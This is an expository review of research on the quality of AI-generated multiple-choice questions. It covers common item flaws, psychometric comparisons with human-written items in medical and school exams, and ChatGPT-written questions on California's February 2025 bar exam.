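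Some items have no correct option. In the nine-tool audit, one question called for the answer "student", but its options were math, reading, science and social studies. *Generating multiple choice questions from a textbook* (Olney, 2023) gave Microsoft's Bing Chat sentences about anatomy and physiology, along with the answer to each question it was to write. Bing Chat's typical error was to leave that answer out of the options. Current models probably do this less often. A mathematics item could also lack a correct option if the model wrote the four numbers before finishing the calculation, though this is conjecture.

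These faults may be rare when the answer is stated in a short passage. In *Quality Assessment Through Learning Engineering*, Christhilf, Huynh and colleagues developed a scoring guide for reading comprehension questions and tried it on 200 generated items. They used a yes or no to score whether the key was correct and whether the distractors were false, because generated questions "rarely include inaccurate answers or accurate distractors". They don't publish a count, but their impression is very different from the 26.7% in the audit. Part of the difference is probably due to the task. The answer to a reading question is in the passage, while the audit's lessons covered statistics and subtle distinctions between technical terms that the tools had to apply to new cases.

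### How options and stems give the answer away

The most common fault in the audit is also the easiest to see:

> What do mitochondria do?
>
> A. Store water
> B. Control cell division
> C. Release most of the energy a cell uses, by breaking down nutrients with the help of oxygen
> D. Copy DNA

A student who knows nothing about cells would probably choose C. The auditors say human test writers make this mistake because they find it easier to write more about the correct answer than about the distractors. A model may have learned the habit from human-written questions. It may also take the correct answer from a full definition in the lesson and then invent the distractors without any text to draw on. Nobody has tested either explanation.

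Nguyen (2026), in *Hidden pitfalls in AI-generated MCQs*, describes a variant in which only the correct answer includes an explanation. For instance, it names a structure and says what the structure does, while the other options only give names. He also noticed that the correct answer was less often option A. Quiz software that shuffles the options removes this second clue but not the difference in length. His letter gives no counts, so it shows that these faults occur but not how often.

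A stem can also share words with the correct answer. In one item from the audit, "inter" and "consistency" appeared in the stem and the correct answer but in none of the distractors, so a student could find the answer by matching words without knowing the concept. This could easily happen when a model builds the stem and the correct answer from the same sentence. Replacing the shared words with synonyms, or also using them in a distractor, would fix the problem.

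### Recall instead of reasoning

An AI-generated question can look like an application of science to real life but test only recall. For example, a teacher asks for a question that makes students reason about air pressure, and the model returns a paragraph about a hiker whose pasta is cooking slowly at 4,000 meters, followed by "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?" Students can ignore the hiker and answer from memory. *AI-Assisted Model for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions* (Krushynska, Ursin and Heilala, 2026) proposes a test that would catch this error. If a student can answer without analyzing the details in the stem, the question does not measure reasoning.

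Older question generators tended to produce recall questions because of how they worked. Krushynska and colleagues describe how these programs found key words in a text, selected sentences that contained them, and replaced the key word with a gap or a question word. The resulting questions could hardly test anything but recall of a stated fact. An LLM does not have to work this way, but most sentences in a textbook state facts, and turning one into a question is still the easiest way to write an item whose key is certainly in the text. A reasoning question needs a new situation, a key that follows from it and distractors that follow from flawed reasoning about it. Shimmei, Uto and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception-Aware Prompting Can Generate Authentic Analytical Multiple-Choice Questions*, name plausible distractors as one of the main challenges in writing such questions, so the difficulty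 with student errors probably contributes to this fault too.

The controls on the teachers' tools may add to the problem. Seven of the nine tools let users set the level of thinking, but usually through broad settings such as "Easy, Medium, Hard". A hard question can still test only recall, for example by asking for an obscure date.

Krushynska and colleagues tried to get better items by splitting the work into three steps. They prompted several AI systems, and a person revised each response before the next prompt. About half of the resulting items were acceptable without further editing, and small corrections fixed many of the others. That seems better than the audit's 20%, but the standards were different and a person had already intervened several times. The result is therefore better evidence of what a teacher and a model can do together than of whether steps help a model working alone.

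### Figures that the learner cannot see

The audit's question about "student" also referred to a "given figure" that was not part of the item. The figure was in the uploaded lesson, and the tool wrote about it as if the student had it too. This probably happened because the tool received a document with pictures but produced only text, and nothing in the process checked whether the stem still made sense without the document.

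The tool had also misunderstood the figure, so putting it back would not have fixed that question. Much newer models still misread pictures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. More time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text. Teachers therefore have more reason to doubt generated questions about a graph or diagram than questions about the accompanying text.

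### Does the model work out the answer first?

An LLM generates each new piece of text based on the text before it. If a prompt asks for the stem, options, key and explanation in that order, the model may produce a key before it has written any reasoning, and then an explanation that justifies that key. This seems to have happened with the moons item. Once Jupiter is given as the answer, a sentence about its size and gravity is a natural continuation, whether or not that sentence is true.

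Writing the key before the working is a plausible cause of wrong keys, especially in problems with several steps, but this remains a conjecture. None of the experiments described here tested it directly by having the same model write the same items with the key before the working and after it, then counting the wrong keys. Many current models also reason in a hidden draft before they write the visible answer, so the order on the page may not be the order they worked in.

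Researchers have tested whether reasoning helps models answer questions. Kelly and colleagues arranged their tasks in groups of four similar versions and had each model attempt every version six times. From these attempts they calculated how often a model would get all four versions right four times in a row, or 16 correct answers out of 16. On mathematical and rule-following tasks, the rate for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was 55.1% with little reasoning and 97.5% with a lot. On visual tasks, the same change raised the rate only from 66.8% to 69.9%. It seems reasonable to expect that more reasoning would also reduce wrong answer keys in mathematics items, but these tests measured how well models answer questions, and writing them is a different task.

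A model can derive the correct result and still give a different final answer. This happened in 42 of the 132 failures on simple text procedures that Kelly and colleagues examined. The smallest models produced 111 of the 132 failures. In a quiz, the same error would produce a question whose explanation contradicts its answer key.

### Reliable once, or reliable every time?

The five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* answered 96% to 98% of the tasks correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when a task counted only if all 16 tries were correct. Small differences between models also grew on this stricter measure, with Claude Opus 5.5 going from 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra to 29.4 points behind.

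These scores also show that GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were concentrated on a few tasks, which it tended to fail every time. It was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors had been random, it would have answered all 16 questions in a group correctly only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶), but it did so for 92.4% of the groups. Given four tries at a task, it got at least one right 97.9% of the time, hardly better than with one. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model in the comparison, improved from 68.7% with one try to 83.6% with four, so many of its errors did not recur on every try.

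Asking the model to answer a generated item again often exposes an unstable error, because the two answers disagree. This check misses stable errors because the model gives the same wrong answer twice. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from tasks that a model always failed, and the rest came from tasks that it sometimes failed.

A model can make the same error nearly every time it answers a question. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the wrong answer to one physics question in 97% of its attempts, although 87% of first-year students got it right. The researchers attributed the failure to the wording and replaced "comoving" with "attached" to isolate its effect. A teacher who had asked GPT-5.2 the original question ten times would probably have seen the same wrong answer every time.

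*Humanity's First Exam* shows that a model can answer nearly everything correctly on a single try and still have a small set of questions that it reliably gets wrong. That finding is relevant to AI-generated quizzes, but the paper's percentages don't estimate how often a quiz will contain a wrong key. Kelly's team kept only tasks that at least one model had already failed, and the models answered questions instead of writing them.

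### Does it help to supply the lesson?

Uploading the course material does not prevent all errors. In the audit, every tool had the lesson, but more than a quarter of the items did not have exactly one correct answer. The early ChatGPT study in immunology also supplied study guides and found many faulty items. Neither study tested the same tool without the material, so the material may still have prevented many errors.

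Yang and Li come closest to a controlled comparison, although they studied wrong solutions, not complete items. They added a short, model-written summary of the subject to some prompts. When both the writing model and the checking model received it, the success rate rose by 8, 1 and 9 percentage points in the three set-ups. When only the checking model received it, the rate fell by 5, 1 and 8 points. These results are too erratic to support a recommendation, given that the study used 20 problems.

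Even when a model is given a source text, it can misunderstand it, as with the literacy skills that became distractors. The auditors had more trouble with nuanced material and complex figures than with plain text, and they advise teachers to choose what they upload accordingly. The text can also be wrong. A model that follows a book printed in March 2023 would name Jupiter as the planet with the most moons, and checking the item against the book would not reveal the error. Supplying the lesson is still useful because it should make items more likely to match the course, but errors in the course material can carry over into the items.

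### What flaws do to scores

In *The Impact of Item-Writing Flaws on Difficulty and Discrimination*, Schmucker and Moore (2025) examined whether breaking item-writing rules affects how questions work. They studied 7,126 multiple-choice questions on science and mathematics, all written by people, using answers from a platform where 448,000 middle and high school students had practiced. A program called SAQUET checked the questions against the 19-criterion rubric.

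The researchers estimated difficulty and discrimination with item response theory, a statistical model in which a student's chance of answering correctly depends on the student's ability *θ*, the item's difficulty *b* and its discrimination *a*:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *b* is the ability at which a student has a 50% chance of answering correctly, so a higher *b* means a harder item, whereas a higher difficulty index means an easier one. A higher *a* means that the chance of a correct answer rises more steeply with ability, so the item separates students better.

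Items with more flaws discriminated slightly worse. The overall correlation was −0.17, so the number of flaws accounts for about 3% of the variation in discrimination. The correlation was −0.28 in physical science and −0.20 in life and earth science, with no detectable link in mathematics. Individual flaws mattered more than the count. When the longest option was the correct one, discrimination was 0.216 lower and difficulty was 0.437 lower than for similar items without that flaw. The table applies these differences to a hypothetical item that starts with discrimination *a* = 1 and difficulty *b* = 0.

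| Student | Chance of success without the flaw | Chance if the key is the longest option |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (*θ* = −1) | 27% | 39% |
| Average (*θ* = 0) | 50% | 58% |
| Strong (*θ* = 1) | 73% | 76% |

The weak student gains 12 percentage points and the strong one only about two, as expected if the length of an option helps people who don't know the answer. The data can't prove that it does, because writers may be more careless with easy questions, or easy topics may lend themselves to long, obvious answers. Testing this would require shortening the correct answers and giving the original and shortened versions to comparable students.

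Items that SAQUET flagged as having more than one correct answer were much easier than the others, with a difficulty 0.715 lower. This is hard to believe as it stands, because a second correct answer that earned no credit should usually make an item harder. Schmucker and Moore suggest that the flaw gives unintended clues to the keyed answer. A simpler explanation is that SAQUET often gets this criterion wrong. In earlier tests it agreed with experts on 94% of individual judgments, but deciding whether an item had a single correct answer was one of its weak points. Schmucker and Moore's data are therefore poor evidence of the harm done by this flaw, the most serious of the 19.

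Moore argues in *The Cognitive Cost of Poor Item Design* that adding up a question's flaws hides their effects, because some flaws should make it easier and others harder. He sorted the 19 criteria into flaws that give clues, flaws that confuse and flaws of structure, then compared response times on 1,230 questions from three sources. Confusing flaws, such as an ambiguous stem or unnecessary details, were associated with response times that were 14% longer on US medical licensing questions, 19% longer on university database questions and 29% longer on third-grade mathematics questions. The medical questions took 86 seconds on average, so a 14% increase is about 12 seconds.

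Clues did not make students faster in any of the three sets, which counts against half of Moore's theory. Clues may raise scores without saving time, or the program may flag shared words that students never notice. Confusing flaws had no clear overall link with difficulty in the medical and mathematics sets. In the medical set, they were associated with longer response times, and longer times with lower scores, but the total effect was close to zero.

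Moore allowed for the length of the stem and the number and length of the options, so the extra reading in longer questions doesn't fully explain the extra seconds. The subject matter could still explain some of them, since a complicated topic takes longer to think about and is harder to write about clearly. The medical estimate also rests on few examples, because only about 30 of the 653 licensing questions had a confusing flaw.

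Like the larger study, this one used questions that were not generated by an LLM. Each flaw may well have a similar effect in generated items, since an ambiguous stem slows a student down whoever wrote it. But the total effect on a quiz depends on which flaws it contains, and the mix varied widely across Moore's three sources. The main flaw was clues in the medical exam and confusing wording in third-grade mathematics. If generated items mostly have overlong keys and weak distractors, as the nine-tool audit suggests, their flaws would mainly give points to students who don't know the material.

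## Are generated questions worse than questions written by people?

People write flawed questions too. Schmucker and Moore measured the effects of item-writing flaws only in questions written by people. A teacher who stops using an LLM still needs questions, so the useful comparison is between generated questions and the ones they would replace.

### A hundred questions from each side

*AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* (Law, So and colleagues, 2025) compared questions written by AI and by people for an exam that doctors in Hong Kong take to enter specialist training in emergency medicine. A panel of 26 experts wrote 100 questions in the usual way. ChatGPT-4o wrote another 100, using the same sample questions and writing guides. Six specialists who had written none of the questions then reviewed both sets.

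| Faults before revision | AI (100 items) | Human (100 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 6 | 4 |
| Irrelevant to emergency medicine | 6 | 0 |
| Unsuitable difficulty | 14 | 1 |
| Duplicate or similar question | 14 | 7 |
| Spelling or grammar error | 0 | 24 |
| Item-writing flaws, total | 37 | 35 |
| *of which:* several correct answers, or none | 11 | 1 |
| *of which:* clues to the answer in the stem | 12 | 0 |
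| *of which:* unclear stem | 3 | 15 |
| *of which:* unnecessary information in the stem | 5 | 10 |

The totals for item-writing flaws are almost equal (37 against 35), but the flaws are not equally serious. The human writers mostly wrote stems that were unclear or too long. ChatGPT wrote clearer stems, but 11 of its items had several correct answers or none, against one human item, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. If the items with factual errors were not among these, as many as 17 AI items and five human items lacked a sound answer.

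The difference in factual errors alone, 6% against 4%, could easily be due to chance. A study would need roughly 1,900 items from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

The reviewers knew which questions came from ChatGPT, because Law and colleagues did not want to disrupt normal exam production. Some reviewers may have judged those questions more harshly. This could explain part of the gap in suitable difficulty, which is a matter of judgment, but it less convincingly explains the items with no single correct answer.

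The reviewers also classed more of ChatGPT's items (84, against 56 of the human ones) as requiring students only to remember or understand something. The prompt hadn't explicitly asked for questions that required more reasoning, so one that did might have narrowed this gap. Drafting took two hours with ChatGPT and 71 person-hours without it, but reviewing the AI set took almost as long (15 hours) as reviewing the human one (17).

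### What the reviews of the literature compare

*The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions* (Riehm, Nanji and colleagues, 2026) comb​ines 15 studies from medicine and related fields in a network meta-analysis, which gives a broader basis for a general answer than a single exam. This method can compare two models that no study tested side by side, as long as each was tested against the same thing, such as human-written questions.

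In Riehm and colleagues' review of 15 studies, experts rated GPT-4's questions about as highly as human-written ones. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4's questions scored 0.13 points lower for relevance, 0.03 lower for clarity and 0.10 lower for the quality of the distractors, and none of these differences was statistically significant. But only five of the 15 studies included human-written questions, and each of the three GPT-4 comparisons used only two studies. Riehm and colleagues graded the certainty of all their results as "very low". Their search ended on November 1, 2024, and ten of the 15 studies used ChatGPT 3.5, so the results mainly apply to models that teachers no longer use.

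The finding that GPT-4's questions are similar to people's also doesn't cover wrong answer keys. Four studies in the analysis measured accuracy, but all of them tested ChatGPT 3.5 or Google's Bard, and none checked human-written questions for comparison. No study used students' answers to compare GPT-4's questions with human-written ones.

A newer and larger review found the same gap on a wider scale. Kıyak, Kaya and Emekli (2026), in *Validity of AI-generated multiple-choice questions in medical education*, searched for studies up to February 2026 and included 71. They sorted the evidence into five kinds that test researchers use to judge whether scores mean what they are supposed to mean:

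- All 71 studies had evidence about content, such as experts' opinions of the items.
- 40 related the results to something else, such as scores on another test.
- 35 examined how people responded to the items.
- 31 reported on internal structure, which includes statistics such as reliability.
- 25 looked at consequences, meaning the effects of using the questions.

Most of the studies relied on expert review and did not test the questions on learners. Consequences, which include any harm to learners, received the least attention. Kıyak and colleagues report error rates from below 1% to 45%. An average would mean little with so wide a range, especially when studies count errors differently. Among the studies that reported them, the median difficulty index was 0.67 and the median discrimination was 0.28. These values are reasonable for an exam, but they cover only generated questions, so they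 don't show whether people would have written better ones.

Relying on expert opinion matters because experts can like questions that work poorly. In *Looks good on paper*, 109 university lecturers chose questions for a mock exam from a mixture of generated and human-written ones, and 45% of their choices were generated. When students answered such questions, the generated ones were psychometrically weaker, meaning they were worse measuring instruments.

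### What test takers' answers show

Several teams have given both kinds of question to real test takers. In the Hong Kong study, both sets were revised first. Law and colleagues pasted the reviewers' comments into ChatGPT, which rewrote its own items, and the reviewers approved the final versions. Twenty-four doctors then took the AI questions as a mock exam and, three weeks later, the human-written questions as the real exam. The AI questions were easier, with an average difficulty index (the share of test takers who answer correctly) of 0.78 against 0.69. The true gap may be larger, since the doctors had three more weeks to study for the human-written set and a stronger reason to try.

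*Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* (Hölzing, Meynhardt and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of question within one regular exam taken by 157 medical students in Germany. Senior staff wrote 15 of the questions. The other 15 came from a model that the researchers had trained further on their lecture slides, past exam questions and other local material. (The paper calls the model GPT-4 in one place and GPT-3.5-Turbo in another.) The students did not know which questions were generated. The two sets had almost the same difficulty and discrimination.

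*Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine* (Sze, 2026) tested a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, with 73 doctors in Singapore. Educators edited 30 of its questions and wrote another 30 on the same topics. The edited AI questions were a little harder than the educators' own, but their average discrimination was half as high. Six of them had negative discrimination, compared with three of the educators' questions. The doctors rated both sets about equally clear and relevant.

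Low discrimination makes a test less reliable, meaning it ranks the same people less consistently. Sze found a reliability of 0.38 for the AI set and 0.60 for the educators' set, on a scale from 0 to 1. To reach 0.70, a test would need an estimated 116 questions like the AI ones, or 48 like the educators'.

The largest of these medical studies is the AHEAD trial, reported in *Psychometric Performance and Student Perceptions of AI- versus Human-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026). Researchers randomly assigned 258 first-year medical students to a mock exam of 112 AI-generated questions or one of 112 human-written questions. Scores were slightly lower on the AI exam, but the difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis. The human-written questions distinguished stronger students from weaker ones slightly better.

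Two smaller comparisons support the same conclusion. In *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, 159 medical students took an online test, and 56% of the AI items fell below 0.20, the usual minimum for discrimination, compared with 26% of the human items. In *AI in radiography education*, 56 students took one exam written by ChatGPT and one written by human experts, and scored similarly on both.

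| Exam | Test takers | Items from each source | Difficulty index (AI / human) | Discrimination (AI / human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency medicine | 24 | 100 | 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Anesthesiology | 157 | 15 | 0.79 / 0.81 | 0.08 / 0.09 |
| Family medicine | 73 | 30 | 0.64 / 0.70 | 0.09 / 0.18 |
| AHEAD trial | 258 | 112 | AI scores slightly lower | AI slightly lower |
| Pediatrics | 159 | about 25 | – | 0.19 / 0.29 |
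| Radiography | 56 | 30 | 0.50 / 0.53 | acceptable in 73% / 87% of items |

The studies calculated discrimination in different ways, so the figures are comparable only within a row. Difficulty shows no consistent pattern, since the AI questions were easier in one exam and slightly harder in others. Discrimination was lower for the AI questions in every row. If AI and human questions discriminated equally well, all six differences would be in the same direction only about once in 32 times. This suggests that AI questions discriminate less well, but these six results don't cover all such studies, and the anesthesiology result could easily have gone the other way.

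### What "no significant difference" leaves open

A difference is statistically significant if it would be unlikely to appear by chance when the two sources are equal. When a study finds no significant difference, the sources may be equal, or the study may be too small to detect a difference.

In the anesthesiology exam, the AI items had an average discrimination of 0.08 and the staff-written items 0.09, and Hölzing and colleagues conclude that the two are comparable. The published averages and spreads give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.08 to 0.06 for the difference. The AI items might therefore barely separate strong students from weak ones, or they might do so clearly better than the staff-written items.

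The researchers also removed one staff item before the analysis because its discrimination was strongly negative (−0.22), but they kept three AI items with slightly negative values. Putting the staff item back lowers the human average to about 0.07, below the AI average. Because this one question changes which source has the higher average, the result can't establish that the sources are equal.

Many of the questions were also too easy to reveal a difference. On nine of the 14 remaining staff items and six of the 15 AI items, more than 90% of students answered correctly. The researchers measured discrimination by comparing the top and bottom 27% of students. If 95% of a class gets an item right, discrimination cannot exceed 0.19 (0.05/0.27), even when every mistake comes from the bottom group.

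Having more test takers doesn't always make it easier to detect a difference in difficulty. In the family medicine study, the doctors scored about two points lower out of 30 on the AI questions, a significant difference (*p* < 0.001). When Sze compared the average difficulty of the items instead, the gap was the same size, about 0.07 per question, but not significant (*p* = 0.29).

Both results are correct, because they concern different things. The doctors' scores show that these 30 AI questions were harder than these 30 human ones, and another group of similar doctors would probably find the same. The item comparison concerns whether new AI questions would also be harder. Questions vary so much in difficulty that 30 from each source are too few to tell. The researchers would need more questions to find out, since testing a thousand more doctors on the same 60 would hardly help.

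The difference in discrimination in that study is borderline. Its *p* value was 0.04, below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above the stricter 0.025 that Sze used because there were two comparisons. The interval for the difference runs from −0.16 to −0.01, so the data fit a large disadvantage for the AI questions much better than an advantage. The result is not evidence that AI and human questions discriminate equally well.

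To show that two sources are equally good for practical purposes, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a difference they could accept, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. Suppose an exam board would accept AI questions whose discrimination is at most 0.05 lower than that of human-written questions. In the Hong Kong study, the interval runs from −0.11 to 0.03, so the board could not accept the AI questions on that evidence, even though the difference was not significant. If questions vary as much as they did in the family medicine study, narrowing the interval to 0.05 on either side takes about 70 questions from each source. Most of the studies in the table had far fewer.

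### Raw output and edited questions

Most of these results describe questions that people had already checked. The 24 doctors in Hong Kong never saw ChatGPT's first drafts, in which 11 of 100 items had several correct answers or none. Once editors have repaired or removed the bad items, an exam can look the same whether the model wrote five bad items or 50. The comparison then measures the combined work of the model and its editors. That may be what an exam board needs to know, but a student who asks a chatbot for a practice quiz gets unedited questions.

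*Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions compared with human-authored items* (2026) examined 48 questions on medical imaging and found no significant differences in difficulty or discrimination between the generated and human-written ones. Test takers could not tell which questions came from GPT-4o. However, experts had overseen the generated questions, so the study provides little evidence about what GPT-4o produces alone. With only 48 questions, it is also weak evidence that generated and human-written questions are equal.

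Unequal editing can even favor the model. In *Can AI Write MCQs?* (Alnomasy, Alrashedi and colleagues, 2026), 27 nursing educators rated 25 questions by ChatGPT and 25 by other educators without knowing which were which. ChatGPT's questions got slightly higher ratings in most categories. But they had gone through repeated prompting and expert refinement, while each human question had been reviewed only once, by the person who wrote it. With the same amount of refinement, the human questions might have matched or beaten ChatGPT's. Alnomasy and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

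Editing doesn't remove every weakness, however. The educators in Singapore checked each AI question for medical accuracy, wording and a single best answer, and reviewed the distractors. Yet 17 of the 30 edited questions had at least three distractors that fewer than 5% of doctors chose, compared with 13 of the educators' own. Editors can look up a false statement and correct it, but it is much harder to predict from reading a question which wrong answer a doctor who half knows the subject will choose. ChatGPT-5.1 was the newest model in any of these comparisons, so there is little sign yet that newer models have solved this problem.

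The AHEAD trial comes closer to testing raw AI output, because its rules prohibited editing the AI questions by hand. The questions were still selected, though. The question writers, who were medical students, could reject a question and have ChatGPT write another until one met their standards, and they also had Google's Gemini check each one.

### Nearly raw questions in a school test

The best evidence on generated questions with little editing comes from Polish schools. In *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues compared GPT-4o's questions with real ones from TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. They did the work for the IEA, which runs TIMSS. They removed duplicates from the generated questions and corrected only small, obvious errors.

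In the autumn of 2024, 1,201 fourth-graders took tests drawn from 96 AI-generated questions and 96 TIMSS questions. Some questions were multiple-choice and others required a written answer. Each child was given only some of the questions, and the researchers used item response theory to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of each one. They counted the questions with at least one statistical problem. The table combines their figures for the two subjects and excludes one TIMSS question because of a technical error.

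| Problem | AI items (96) | TIMSS items (95) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one problem of any kind | 55 (57%) | 37 (39%) |
| Negative discrimination | 4 | 0 |
| Low but positive discrimination | 11 | 6 |
| Too easy | 14 | 4 |
| Too difficult | 18 | 1 |
| A distractor that almost nobody chose | 16 | 23 |

Problems were more common in the AI questions than in the TIMSS questions, by 18 percentage points overall (95% confidence interval roughly 4 to 32). Most of the gap came from science, where 32 of 48 AI questions had a problem, compared with 19 of 48 TIMSS questions. In mathematics, 23 of 48 AI questions and 18 of 47 TIMSS questions had a problem.

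GPT-4o's main weakness was matching difficulty to the ability of nine- and ten-year-olds. A third of its questions were too easy or too difficult, compared with about one in 20 TIMSS questions. A question counted as too difficult only if an average pupil would have at most a 12% chance of solving it, assuming typical discrimination. When asked for "more challenging" questions, GPT-4o produced some very hard ones but also some very easy ones.

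The real test questions had more distractors that almost nobody chose. This favors GPT-4o, but less than it seems to, because the researchers didn't check for such distractors in questions that at least 85% of pupils got right. That would have excluded some of the AI questions that were too easy.

GPT-4o also produced close duplicates, which made up about 10% of its questions. The researchers removed these, but some overlap remained. Two of the questions that pupils answered required the area of a rectangle measuring 8 by 5 centimeters. Other questions made no sense. One asked for the largest number a pupil could add to 84 and still get a multiple of 4, but there is no largest number because adding any multiple of 4 works.

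Despite these faults, the two kinds of question measured much the same ability. The estimated correlation between pupils' ability on the AI questions and on the TIMSS questions was 0.88 in mathematics and 0.90 in science. A long enough test of AI questions would therefore rank pupils in roughly the same order as the TIMSS questions. That is reassuring for a test used only to rank pupils, but the quality of the other 95 questions doesn't help a pupil who studies from one with a wrong answer.

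A third of the AI questions had been selected by teachers. Of these 32 questions, 18 had at least one problem, about the same as in the two groups that teachers had not selected (18 and 19 of 32). The teachers' choices had fewer problems in science but more in mathematics. The groups are small, but the results show no sign that choosing questions by eye makes up for not trying them out with pupils.

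### Which people?

Muszyński and colleagues call their results a "worst-case scenario", partly because they compared unpolished drafts with TIMSS questions, which are some of the most carefully developed school questions in the world. Experts write, edit and test TIMSS questions, and many never reach the final test. Even so, 39% of the TIMSS questions had at least one statistical problem in the Polish sample, which suggests that professionally written questions often miss the usual standard for a "good" item.

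In the AHEAD trial, GPT-4's questions were nearly as good as those written by medical students who had passed the course a year earlier. In Poland, GPT-4o's questions were clearly worse than those written by professional test developers. The AHEAD trial's much lower human standard probably explains some of this difference, but it can't explain all of it because the studies also differed in subject, pupils' age and the amount of checking.

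Most teachers have to choose between a model's first draft and questions they write in a hurry, with no panel to review either. None of these studies compared those two. The model would probably do better in that comparison, because hurried questions are likely to have more faults than the TIMSS items or the reviewed exam questions from Hong Kong. But a teacher has to think of an answer to each question while writing it, and might notice if there were none.

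## What happened when generated questions reached a real exam and a real school?

On California's February 2025 bar exam, which people must pass to practice law in the state, 29 of the 200 multiple-choice questions came from ChatGPT. The California State Auditor (2026) reported that 13 of the 29 (45%) had "performance issues". So did 19 of the 117 questions (16%) from Kaplan, a test preparation company, and 8 of the 54 (15%) taken from the question bank for another law exam. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in a thousand. But a performance issue is a statistical warning sign, not a finding that the marked answer was wrong, and the AI questions were written and edited differently from the rest.

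### Why a testing contractor turned to ChatGPT

The State Bar of California, which licenses the state's lawyers, used to buy its multiple-choice questions from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE). The NCBE does not allow remote exams, and the State Bar wanted to offer one, mainly to save money. According to the auditor's report, *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026), the State Bar signed a contract with Kaplan in August 2024. That left six months to write and check a new set of questions, which can take the NCBE three years.

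The contract specified seven subjects but not the topics within them. For three of the subjects, the State Bar planned to use questions written for its exam for first-year law students. That exam leaves out much of criminal procedure, including police searches and confessions. Staff noticed the gap only in October. They assumed that Kaplan had no time to fill it, so they asked ACS Ventures, a contractor hired to analyze the bar exam's statistics, to do it.

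ACS had already used ChatGPT to write 14 questions for a trial exam in November, and 11 of those were used on the real exam. For the missing topics, it wrote new prompts and edited the results into a standard structure. According to the State Bar of California's April 2025 *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*, ACS did not check whether the questions were legally accurate, free of bias or suitable for new lawyers, and left that to the State Bar's reviewers.

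### Who checked the questions

Panels drawn from 17 people, mostly law school staff and recently licensed lawyers, reviewed all the questions without knowing who had written them. They looked for legal errors, bias and questions at the wrong level. A legal expert was then supposed to edit each question and confirm its answer key. The NCBE uses two experts for each of the seven subjects, while the State Bar had one for all 200 questions.

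The State Bar also skipped most of the pretesting. The NCBE first puts every new question in an exam unscored to see how people answer it. The State Bar tried out 49 questions in November and kept the best 35, so the other 165 exam questions were new when people's licenses depended on them. Of the 35, 23 had missed the expert's regular review because there wasn't time. The State Bar then left them unedited because any change would have made the November statistics useless.

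The expert did not go through all 200 questions until twelve days before the exam. He found 60 that needed small corrections and six more with possible legal errors. Nobody corrected them, because the State Bar of California had already printed the exam materials and uploaded the questions. This late review probably explains why the State Bar could tell the court that an expert had reviewed every question before the exam, while the California State Auditor criticized it for using 23 unreviewed questions.

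None of the six questions with possible legal errors came from ChatGPT. Four came from Kaplan and two from the first-year exam's question bank. This is the most direct evidence about legal accuracy in this case, but it is weak. Even if AI questions were as likely to contain errors as the others, there would be a 39% chance that none of the six came from ChatGPT. The evidence also rests on one person's judgment under time pressure.

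### What "performance issues" means

After the exam, ACS analyzed the answers of about 4,200 test takers and flagged questions for four reasons:

- 23 had low or negative discrimination.
- 14 were too difficult.
- 12 had too many options that almost nobody chose. The goal was for at least three of the four options to attract 5% of test takers each.
- 9 were too easy.

Eighteen questions had more than one of these problems, so the total was 40. None of the four problems concerns whether a question gets the law right. For example, 96% of people correctly answered each of two AI questions, but a question that easy can still be legally accurate.

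Two other AI questions on criminal law show why the type of flag matters. In one, only 18% of test takers chose the key and 56% chose the same wrong option. Discrimination was still positive (0.14), meaning stronger test takers were more likely to choose the key, so the question was probably just hard. In the other, 34% chose the key and 50% chose another option, but discrimination was −0.15, the same pattern as in the moons item with Jupiter as its key. The cause could be a wrong key, a second defensible answer or a misleading stem, and someone would have to read the question to find out which.

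The 45% figure also depends on the limits used to flag questions. The State Bar's published targets were a difficulty index between 0.30 and 0.80, discrimination above 0.10, and three options that each attracted at least 5% of test takers. Of the 29 AI questions, 20 (69%) missed at least one of these targets, so the flags must have used looser limits. The comparison between sources is therefore more informative than the percentage itself.

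| | AI (ACS) | Kaplan | First-year exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 29 | 117 | 54 |
| Flagged for performance issues | 13 (45%) | 19 (16%) | 8 (15%) |
| Negative discrimination | 6 (21%) | 9 (8%) | 2 (4%) |
| Removed from scoring | 6 (21%) | 17 (15%) | 6 (11%) |
| Possible legal error | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Average discrimination, scored questions | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Average discrimination, all questions | 0.13 | about 0.18 | about 0.18 |

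The last row is calculated from the State Bar's figures for scored and removed questions.

Negative discrimination is probably the most useful row for anyone worried about wrong keys. It affected 21% of the AI questions and 6% of all the others, a difference that chance would produce about 2% of the time. The removals are less informative because the State Bar had always planned to leave 25 questions unscored, as the NCBE does. It ended up removing 29 because of doubts about legal accuracy, and some of those had good statistics. All six removed AI questions had negative discrimination, compared with 11 of the 23 removed questions from other sources.

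### Was ChatGPT to blame?

The AI questions were prepared the least carefully, since no lawyer checked ChatGPT's drafts before they reached the panels. A team of lawyers wrote and edited Kaplan's questions over several rounds, and Kaplan got its drafts back when the panels wanted changes. Some of the gap is probably due to comparing lightly edited AI drafts with questions that lawyers had already worked on.

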